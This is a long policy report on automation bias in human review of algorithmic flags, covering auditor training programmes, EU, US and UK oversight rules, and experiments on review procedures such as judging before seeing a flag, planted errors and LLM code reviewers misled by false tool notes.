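TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, describes the course as self-paced, with no deadline, and suitable for auditors, IT professionals and anyone else interested. People who complete all the modules receive a certificate. Automation bias would fit into the first module and data provenance into the second, but the published outline mentions neither by name.

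France's supreme audit institution, the Cour des Comptes, has adopted two guides on generative AI, which produces text or images. One guide introduces auditors to the technology and the precautions it requires, and the other discusses strategy and possible uses throughout an audit, according to *Two guides on generative artificial intelligence*, a notice from the European organisation of supreme audit institutions (EUROSAI).

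Demand for training auditors to question automated flags will probably grow. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports on a survey in which 90% of more than 60 supreme audit institutions were planning to use AI in their audits. Egypt's audit office presented the survey at a world congress, where delegates called for training in "algorithm literacy".

That literacy should include base rates. Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor, told delegates that governments cannot release machine-learning systems that are "85% correct". An auditor who applied her warning only to overall accuracy might still pass the system in the opening example, even though most of its flags are wrong.

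The congress also heard that India's audit office uses AI to look for signs of collusion in public procurement, such as several bidders sharing an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. These bidders may be secretly working together, but they may also rent desks in the same building or have paid the same consultant to upload their bids. Auditors could practise on closed cases of each kind and learn what to request next, such as a lease or the consultant's contract.

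Practice in questioning automated results matters more as software gets faster. Kenya's audit office is piloting an AI tool on the financial statements of more than 9,000 public entities. Tasks that used to take half an hour to several days now take three to five seconds, so auditors will spend more of their time deciding what to do about the results.

### How common training is

Digital Watch reports that, of the 15 public audit institutions consulted for the OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, 13 (87%) offered AI-related training, 12 (80%) had internal guidelines or policies on AI and 10 (67%) had a formal AI strategy. The training figure includes any institution that offered training, however short, and does not show how many auditors took it or what they learned. The OECD still lists limited technical expertise among the main obstacles to wider use of AI.

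Between May 2024 and December 2025, 12 supreme audit institutions examined how prepared their governments were for AI. Every country reported a similar shortage of AI experts, according to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). The audit recommends role-based training for government staff, which teaches people what their particular job requires. The foreword adds that audit institutions also need the skills to audit AI with confidence.

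The summary does not specify what people in each role should learn. In a benefit agency, caseworkers could learn which records produce a flag and which cases the system tends to get wrong. Analysts could learn how reviewers' mistakes distort the labels used to train the next model, and managers could learn why a high acceptance rate does not prove that the flags are good. Many governments would struggle to tell whether such training worked because, according to the audit, their performance measures often focus on efficiency and they do not consistently evaluate their AI projects.

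In *From sceptics to enthusiasts*, Alonso-Morales, Saez-Martín and colleagues (2026) surveyed 557 external public auditors in Europe and grouped them by their readiness for AI and attitudes towards it. An audit office might use these groups to decide whom to train first. But enthusiasts may not make the best reviewers, since people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors in the experiment with company emissions reports.

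### Internal auditors and professional bodies

Training for internal auditors concentrates on using AI. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, offers a course on writing prompts and a certificate on AI in coordinated assurance, in which audit, risk and compliance teams plan their checks together. The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* cites a survey in which 35% of respondents reported using AI extensively to plan audits, but only 19% in fieldwork, where auditors gather and test evidence. If use in fieldwork rises to the same level, many more internal auditors will have to judge individual AI outputs.

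The insurer MetLife teaches its internal auditors both to use AI and to audit it. In its "Using AI" boot camps, auditors learn how Microsoft's Copilot can help with common tasks in their role. In its "Auditing AI" workshops, they plan an audit of one of the company's real AI uses and test the controls on it. The exercise covers those controls, not whether particular outputs are right.

Stefan Lundborg, a former head of internal audit at a Swedish university, told the IIA that auditors need to know about the data as well as the model, so that they can recognise errors in output that looks reasonable. This comes close to an argument for teaching data provenance. The IIA's list of resources includes no course devoted to data provenance.

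Public-sector teams also start with prompts. *5 Ways to Build Internal Audit's AI Skills* (Wamsley, 2026) describes workshops at a US federal agency in California, where auditors learn what prompts are and show colleagues how they use AI. In Utah, two interns taught an hour-long class on building and checking AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. One adviser recommends a checklist that reminds auditors to validate AI's work before they use it. Skitka's flight experiment gives some reason to doubt that such a reminder would work, because the word "Verify" on the screen did not significantly reduce errors.

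The California agency also rates its auditors partly on their use of AI, and to get a high score they have to demonstrate how they use it. The supervisor in charge wants them to think critically about the output and disclose when they have used AI, but the rating could still discourage them from rejecting the output. An auditor who tries a tool, finds that its flags are mostly wrong and returns to manual testing may have less AI use to demonstrate than one who accepts the flags. The agency could avoid this by giving equal credit for a well-documented decision not to rely on the tool.

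In *Building trust in AI*, the Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA), a British professional body, recommends several levels of knowledge, from a general understanding of how AI systems work to specialised skills such as detecting algorithmic bias. Civil servants can learn the basics through a free government scheme called GetTech Certified. CIPFA suggests that organisations share tools and training for the specialised skills, which are too costly for many teams to develop alone. Lessons about individual flags are harder to share. For example, a caseworker who checks payroll matches for a council gains little from knowing that travel data miss journeys through Dublin.

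ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification and pass a multiple-choice exam on AI governance, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques. Such an exam can test whether candidates know what drift is, but it is a weaker test of whether they would phone an employer about a flag that looks convincing.

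### Practice on flags and tests of the training

The table compares the topics listed in the programmes' public descriptions. A full syllabus may include more, and an organisation may have evaluated its training without publishing the results.

| Programme | Main skill | Data provenance | Feature engineering | Model limits | Practice on wrong flags | Measured effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
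| Machine-learning audit guide | Auditing AI | Data quality and management | Model development in general | Testing, bias and monitoring | Not mentioned | No evaluation found |
| "Auditing AI in the Public Sector" | Auditing AI | Data governance | Not mentioned | Risks and human oversight | Not mentioned | No evaluation found |
| French generative-AI guides | Using AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Precautions for use | Not mentioned | No evaluation found |
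| IIA course and certificate | Using AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Risk and oversight | Not mentioned | No evaluation found |
| MetLife boot camps and workshops | Using and auditing AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Governance controls | Not mentioned | No evaluation found |
| Workshops at the US federal agency | Using AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Critical thinking about output | Not mentioned | No evaluation found |
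| ISACA credential | Auditing AI | Data management | Not mentioned | Risks and testing | Not mentioned | No evaluation found |

The Estonian-led course would be a good place to measure the effect of training, because auditors anywhere can take it online. Its organisers could prepare 40 closed cases, 20 with correct flags and 20 with wrong ones. When auditors enrol, they could randomly assign half to judge the cases before the first module and half to judge them after the last. If the course helps, auditors who judge the cases afterwards should accept fewer wrong flags and dismiss no more of the correct ones.

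Suppose untrained auditors accept 40% of wrong flags and the organisers want to be able to detect a fall to 30%. If they use the usual 5% threshold for significance and want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the number of judgements of wrong flags they need in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.4-0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

Eighteen auditors per group, judging 20 wrong flags each, would be enough only if each auditor's judgements were independent. But a trusting auditor will accept many flags and a suspicious one will accept few, so 20 judgements from one person are less informative than one judgement each from 20 people. If the correlation between one auditor's judgements is 0.1, the organisers need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many judgements, which is about 1,020 per group, from 51 or 52 auditors. They should recruit more than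 that, since some auditors will drop out. To keep the groups comparable, they could count only people who finish the course in either group.

### AI literacy and human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Its broadest training duty, on AI literacy (Article 4), covers organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally. Audit firms and public audit offices in the EU therefore have this duty towards their own staff.

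Lawmakers weakened Article 4 of the EU AI Act in July 2026. The original text, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 4)*, required measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a particular level, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) states that they need not guarantee that every individual becomes competent.

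*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, describes the change to the AI literacy article as a shift from a duty of result to a duty of effort. This overstates the difference, because the old article also required only an organisation's best effort. Neither version sets a number of hours, a syllabus or a test. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms, so an employer could plausibly argue that a short class on prompts supports it. National market surveillance authorities supervise and enforce the article, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

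Articles 14 and 26 deal more directly with reviewers, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that public authorities use to decide who can receive or keep essential benefits. Article 14 requires the supplier to design and provide the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

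The instructions for use required by Article 13 could provide some of the material for this training. Suppliers must describe the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks in them and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the data behind it. But the instructions are for the organisation using the system, and the article does not require anyone to put the relevant facts next to each flag.

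None of these articles binds benefit agencies yet. The amendments delayed their application to high-risk uses, such as benefit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. None of the 11 changes listed in the guide to the amendments alters the wording of the articles on human oversight.

When the duties apply, an agency will still have to decide what competence means. Awareness of automation bias is a low standard, since the physicians in Pakistan did much worse with flawed advice even after 20 hours of training. The Act does not specify how much time a reviewer should have for each case or require agencies to test reviewers on a mixture of right and wrong flags.

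Many flags also fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include tools that flag ledger entries for financial auditors. Its preamble says that AI intended for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. The preamble also says that the definition of AI should not cover systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. An income-averaging rule like Robodebt's would therefore probably not count as AI, although reviewers can rely too heavily on a simple rule as easily as on a trained model.

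### American and British rules for public agencies

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI at federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate it are trained well enough to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. They should repeat this training periodically and tailor it to each system.

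Training of this kind is more likely than a general course on AI to teach a reviewer where a model fails. But each agency decides how often to provide it and what to include, and the memorandum sets no standard for how well staff must judge wrong outputs after training. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements with a written justification. The memorandum does not bind private audit firms or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the American supreme audit institution. According to Wamsley, the GAO told Congress in March 2026 that federal staff might not have enough expertise or training in AI.

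Under British data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These particular duties do not apply when reviewers are meaningfully involved, so the definition of meaningful involvement is very important.

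The Act does not fully define the term. It requires organisations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and allows ministers to add detail through regulations. It sets no specific duty to train reviewers, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, advises organisations to do so in its guidance. Under that guidance, reviewers should consider all the available evidence and have the authority and competence to go against the software's recommendation.

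DWP lists no required training for its advances model, but caseworkers' ordinary training in benefit claims may well be enough to make their involvement meaningful. Checking this would require measuring how often caseworkers approve honest claims that the model referred by mistake, and the law does not require DWP to publish that figure.

### What audit regulators require

Financial auditors have to follow auditing standards as well as the general law. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues ISA (UK) 220, on the quality of individual audits. Its guidance lists automation bias among the unconscious biases that can weaken professional scepticism, and suggests warning the team about situations in which bias is more likely. The partner in charge must make sure that the team as a whole has the competence it needs. A junior auditor can therefore investigate flags without knowing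 much about the tool, as long as a colleague does.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, amended its standards in 2024 to cover software-based analysis. The changes apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. When auditors use criteria to select items for investigation, they must consider whether those items contradict their original risk assessment, reveal a new risk, or indicate an error or a weak control. The rule targets a real problem, since many auditors in the experiment with a colleague's charts failed to act on a warning sign. But it does not set an acceptable false-alarm rate or describe how firms should train the people who investigate the items.

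In 2025 the FRC reviewed how the six largest British audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI, and found that the firms did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality.

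## Changes to the review procedure that reduce overreliance

Even a well-trained reviewer may have only two minutes to handle a flag and no payslip to check it against. Ugale argues that agencies should treat how people use AI tools as a design problem, which is a reason to change the review procedure before retraining reviewers. HMRC's child benefit scheme partly supports this view, because no training could have helped caseworkers while the payroll check came after payments had stopped. But checking payroll before stopping payments also required staff who could read the records.

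### Judging the case before seeing the flag

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used simulated criminal cases to test whether people judge more accurately when they decide before seeing an AI system's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in an online sample from Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The statements in each case all supported the same conclusion. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and was right in the first two and wrong in the third.

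Half of the participants saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement on a new screen. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The results for the third case were as follows.

| | AI first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgement | 37% | 66% |
| Correct when they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment | 34% | 43% |

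The gap between 37% and 66% measures how much the AI's mistake lowered accuracy, because the group that scored 66% had not yet seen it. The gap doesn't measure what an agency would gain by adopting the new order, because that group's accuracy fell to 43% once they saw the wrong assessment. That is not significantly better than the other group's 34%.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright, while 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI and the witnesses. An agency that counted overrides would record those 67 as having rejected the AI's assessment.

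The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 among those who had. But writing down a sound judgement first did not stop people from abandoning it after they saw the assessment. Once everyone had seen it, 31% of the group that judged first and 30% of the other group handled all three cases correctly.

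Seeing the flag first can even be better. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants each secretly choose to split a prize or steal it. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% steal. Viewers predicted a contestant's choice correctly 53.5% of the time, and an algorithm did so 65.6% of the time.

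In the main experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips. Some saw flags on four of the clips, and three of the four flags were right.

| Type of flag | Correct without flags | Correct, flag before the clip | Correct, flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely to steal | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Very unlikely to steal | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |

Only the rise from 40.7% to 60.9% is statistically significant. People who saw the flag after the clip mostly kept their own opinion, and they became more confident in it.

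Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reviewed 13 earlier studies. Advice influenced people in all nine studies that presented it early, and had little effect in the four that presented it late. In one of those four, restaurant inspectors who had already ranked the restaurants largely ignored an algorithm's ranking. The studies covered very different jobs, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

People who judge a case before seeing the software's answer seem to give that answer less weight, whether it is right or wrong. This helps when their own judgement is better than the software's and does harm when it is worse. The participants in Spain had clear witness statements, while the television viewers had little more than a contestant's face and voice. A caseworker with payslips and a tenancy agreement is more like the participants in Spain, and one with only an application form is more like the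 television viewers. An agency can find out whether judging first is likely to help by measuring how well its staff judge cases without flags.

Hiding a flag is also harder in an office than in a laboratory. If caseworkers receive only flagged claims, they know that every claim has a flag. For advances, DWP partly avoids this by also referring some requests that its model scored as low risk. If the agency in the opening example added one unflagged claim for each of its 5,750 flagged ones, it would have to review 11,500 claims. It would take less work to tell caseworkers that a claim is flagged but withhold the score and the reasons until they have written down a view. Neither experiment tested this weaker version.

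Agudo and colleagues suggest that the reviewer should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. This keeps the first judgement on record, so the reviewer cannot quietly drop it. The procedure could take a lot of staff time where most flags are wrong. At the agency in the example, a perfect reviewer would disagree with 4,950 of the 5,750 flags and send all 4,950 to the committee.

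### Forced reflection

Asking people for a first judgement is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step meant to make them think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task in which people had to find and replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a dish. The functions reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did, but did not eliminate it.

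People performed better with the designs they trusted and liked less, so an agency that chose a procedure by surveying its staff might reject the one that worked. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others. An agency's average results could therefore improve even if its least reflective reviewers, who may need the most help, hardly improved.

In a benefit office, the forced step could be a question on the decision screen, such as "What evidence other than the flag supports this decision?" Caseworkers should have to answer it whether they uphold the flag or dismiss it. If only dismissals need an explanation, the question adds to the work of overriding a flag. Even when both decisions require an answer, the question may lose its effect once caseworkers start pasting in the same sentence repeatedly.

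### Planting known errors

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that bored staff miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. Airports have the same problem with X-ray screening, since hardly any bags contain a bomb. Their software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. The screener gets practice and feedback, and the airport learns how often its staff miss a weapon.

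A benefit agency could do the same with closed cases whose outcomes it has thoroughly checked. Its ordinary work may contain thousands of wrong flags, but nobody knows which ones they are. Because the agency knows the right answer to each planted case, it can measure how many wrong flags its reviewers uphold.

Estimating how often reviewers uphold wrong flags would require planting a fair number of them. If a team upholds 30 of 100 planted wrong flags, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 22% to 40%. If one caseworker upholds 6 of 20, the interval runs from about 15% to 52%, which is far too wide for ranking individual staff.

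The planted cases should also include correct flags and improper claims that the system didn't flag. Otherwise, caseworkers could pass every test by dismissing whatever looks planted. The agency has to make sure that a test case never triggers a real letter or stops a real payment.

Planted errors may change reviewers' behaviour as well as measure it. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had met one wrong diagnosis early on were much less likely to follow a later wrong one. But whereas a screener can see a knife in an X-ray image, the evidence against a fraud flag may be held by the employer and missing from the case file. Planted cases test whether reviewers use the evidence in the file, but reveal little about whether they would look for more.

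### Sampling unflagged cases

None of these measures helps with problems in cases that reviewers never open. An agency can look for those problems by checking a random sample of unflagged cases, but this gives only a rough estimate when problems are rare. In the opening example, 1,000 random checks would be expected to find two improper claims. From that result, the agency could conclude only that the 94,250 unflagged claims probably included between about 20 and 680 improper ones. If the checks found none, there could still be about 280.

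The agency would find more missed claims by concentrating its checks on claims that scored just below the threshold. If 10,000 of these contained half of the missed claims, 1,000 checks there would find about ten. The agency should still check some low-scoring claims, because a model's worst misses may be cases it rates as safe. To estimate the total number of missed claims, it has to weight the rate found in each group by the number of claims in that group.

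A random sample also produces labels that do not depend on earlier flags, which helps correct the distortion that uneven auditing causes in training data. The main drawback is the burden on honest people whom the agency has no reason to suspect. The agency can reduce this burden by starting with records it already holds and continuing payments during the check.

### Time and authority to disagree

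Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that human oversight can fail because overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). A reviewer can also satisfy a rule requiring human involvement but lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system, according to a commentary in FedScoop.

Longer reviews require many more staff hours. The 5,750 flags in the example take about 190 hours to review at two minutes each, and 1,150 hours at the 12 minutes that the Douglas County teams spent on a case. An agency that cannot hire more staff could raise the threshold and give each of the fewer flags a proper review, though it would then miss more improper claims. The evidence that extra time improves decisions is fairly weak, since the countdown in the pathology experiment made harmful switches larger but no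 more frequent.

Reviewers with the authority to override a tool may rarely use it if doing so takes extra work. Prison officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend, and a different person has to approve any change to the software's rating. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, and that only 18% of the inmates it rated as high risk reoffended. These figures aren't enough to determine how many ratings the officials should have changed, because the 3.2% covers all inmates and the 18% only those rated high risk. But requiring another person's approval makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, as it did for some of Allegheny County's call workers.

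An agency could require a second signature for a random share of all decisions instead of only for overrides. Rewarding well-founded scepticism may also help, though it did not work on auditors when false alarms were common.

### A warning beside each recommendation

Software can also warn reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this approach. Qazi and colleagues, who also ran the earlier trial of physicians in Pakistan, asked 72 AI-trained physicians to evaluate six written cases. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

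Half of the trial tested ChatGPT's recommendations alone. In the other half, physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test), and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw the benchmark figure and the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The trial cannot show which of the two made the difference, because the same physicians received both.

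The signal is itself an automated flag, and it can be wrong. Three models that learned from similar texts may share a mistake, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a physician more likely to accept it. Even if the signal turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and only 10% of right ones, the chance that a red light marked a wrong recommendation would also depend on how often the advice is wrong.

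| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Share of red signals that are justified |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 89% |
| 5% | 30% |

A hospital with a more accurate system would see mostly false warnings, and its physicians might learn to ignore them. A trial with errors in half of the cases cannot show whether the benefit would remain if they did.

### An AI system as the second reviewer

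An agency might hope to avoid automation bias by giving the review to another AI system, which does not get tired or fear a supervisor. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested language models that review code for security flaws with the help of notes from an analysis program. They used 916 vulnerable functions, each paired with its repaired version, and compared the effects of true and false notes about the same operations.

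Some of the false notes were alarms that the repaired code lacked a safety check it actually had, and others were assurances that the vulnerable code had a check it lacked. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, but false assurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws in five of them, by 11 to 19 points.

The difference came mainly from whether the models checked the notes. In an ordinary review, one DeepSeek model disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers, but the false assurance in only 28%. When the researchers explicitly asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

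Better instructions did not reliably reduce overreliance, and a separate verification step worked better. Instructions that presented the assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, a gain that could be due to chance. The verification step checked every note against the code before the review and listed the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, it raised accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not reduce accuracy with true notes. The gain for a second model was half as large and not significant. The step also doubled the number of calls to the model.

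For a benefit agency, this suggests that an AI reviewer might be useful for clearing false alarms but poor at finding improper claims that the first system passed. Even this may be optimistic, because the models could settle most questions by reading the code, whereas an AI reviewer with an incomplete claimant file has nothing comparable to check a flag against.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

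Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that such policies can do harm. His argument runs as follows:

1. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions as long as a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The requirement therefore gives little protection, but it makes faulty tools look safe enough to adopt.
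4. It also lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their tools cause.
5. Agencies should therefore have to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they propose. The public should then review this case through a democratic process, and the agency should need approval before it adopts the tool.

Official advice often treats human review as a safeguard. The GAO, for example, says that agencies using AI and data analytics against fraud need reliable data and "a human in the loop".

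Human review can make a tool easier to adopt. For example, Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, writes that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has avoided the "high-impact" label in White House memorandum M-25-21 for several immigration enforcement tools by arguing that staff do not rely fully on the output. One tool, a surveillance tower, alerts border agents when it detects a person, vehicle or animal. DHS says the tower "merely alerts" agents. Froude objects that the alerts determine where agents go, since they cannot watch the whole border themselves.

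Her objection is strong here, because the label applies when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision, even if it is not the only one. A department that cites human review to avoid the label also avoids the memorandum's duty to train the people who operate the tool. Froude calls it a myth that people can review an output without being influenced by it. If she means that their review is worthless, she goes too far, since nearly nine in ten of the Dutch citizens on the imaginary school board overrode the algorithm's score.

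The best reply to Green is that some reviewers have caught real errors, as Allegheny County's call workers did when they could consult the original records. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (Arizona State University, 2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment with loan evaluators and an algorithm that was already highly accurate. Evaluators who could see the main reasons for its recommendations chose better cases to disagree on, though they did not disagree much more often. They were more likely to override the algorithm when its reasons seemed to contradict each other, and those overrides tended to improve the decision. They turned away fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

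These cases show that oversight can work when reviewers have good evidence and use it selectively. They are consistent with Green's proposal, which allows human oversight if there is evidence for it. Allegheny County could cite its own records, but DWP would find it harder to provide such evidence for the advances model without an independent measure of precision. Agencies would also find it difficult to win public approval while they keep their models' inputs secret to avoid helping fraudsters.

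Weak oversight doesn't justify removing the reviewer either. Robodebt dropped most of the earlier manual checks and raised false debts on a huge scale. A caseworker who catches only half of the wrong flags still protects many people, as long as the agency doesn't use her presence as an excuse to send her more of them.

### Testing people and software together

Ugale proposes that agencies use pilots and audits to find out how people use a tool, as well as whether its model is accurate. This would supply the evidence Green asks for. An agency could give comparable groups of staff the same closed cases under different procedures, then count how often each group accepts wrong flags and rejects correct ones. The following invented results are for 200 correct flags and 800 wrong ones.

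| Procedure | Correct flags dismissed | Wrong flags upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see no flag | 80 | 120 |
| Staff see the flag first | 40 | 240 |
| Staff judge first, then see the flag | 60 | 140 |

In the first row, staff "dismiss" a correct flag when they approve the improper claim, and "uphold" a wrong flag when they refuse the proper claim. Staff who see the flag first catch 20 more improper claims than staff who judge first, but they also wrongly refuse 100 more honest people. Showing the flag first is better only if missing an improper claim is more than five times as bad as refusing an honest person. Testing only the model's accuracy would not reveal this trade-off to the agency, because the result would be the same for all three procedures.

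The pilot has to use the same staff, caseload and order of steps as the rollout. HMRC's pilot tested people and data together, using experienced staff who checked payroll records first. Its results no longer applied to the rollout once HMRC changed the staff and the payroll check.
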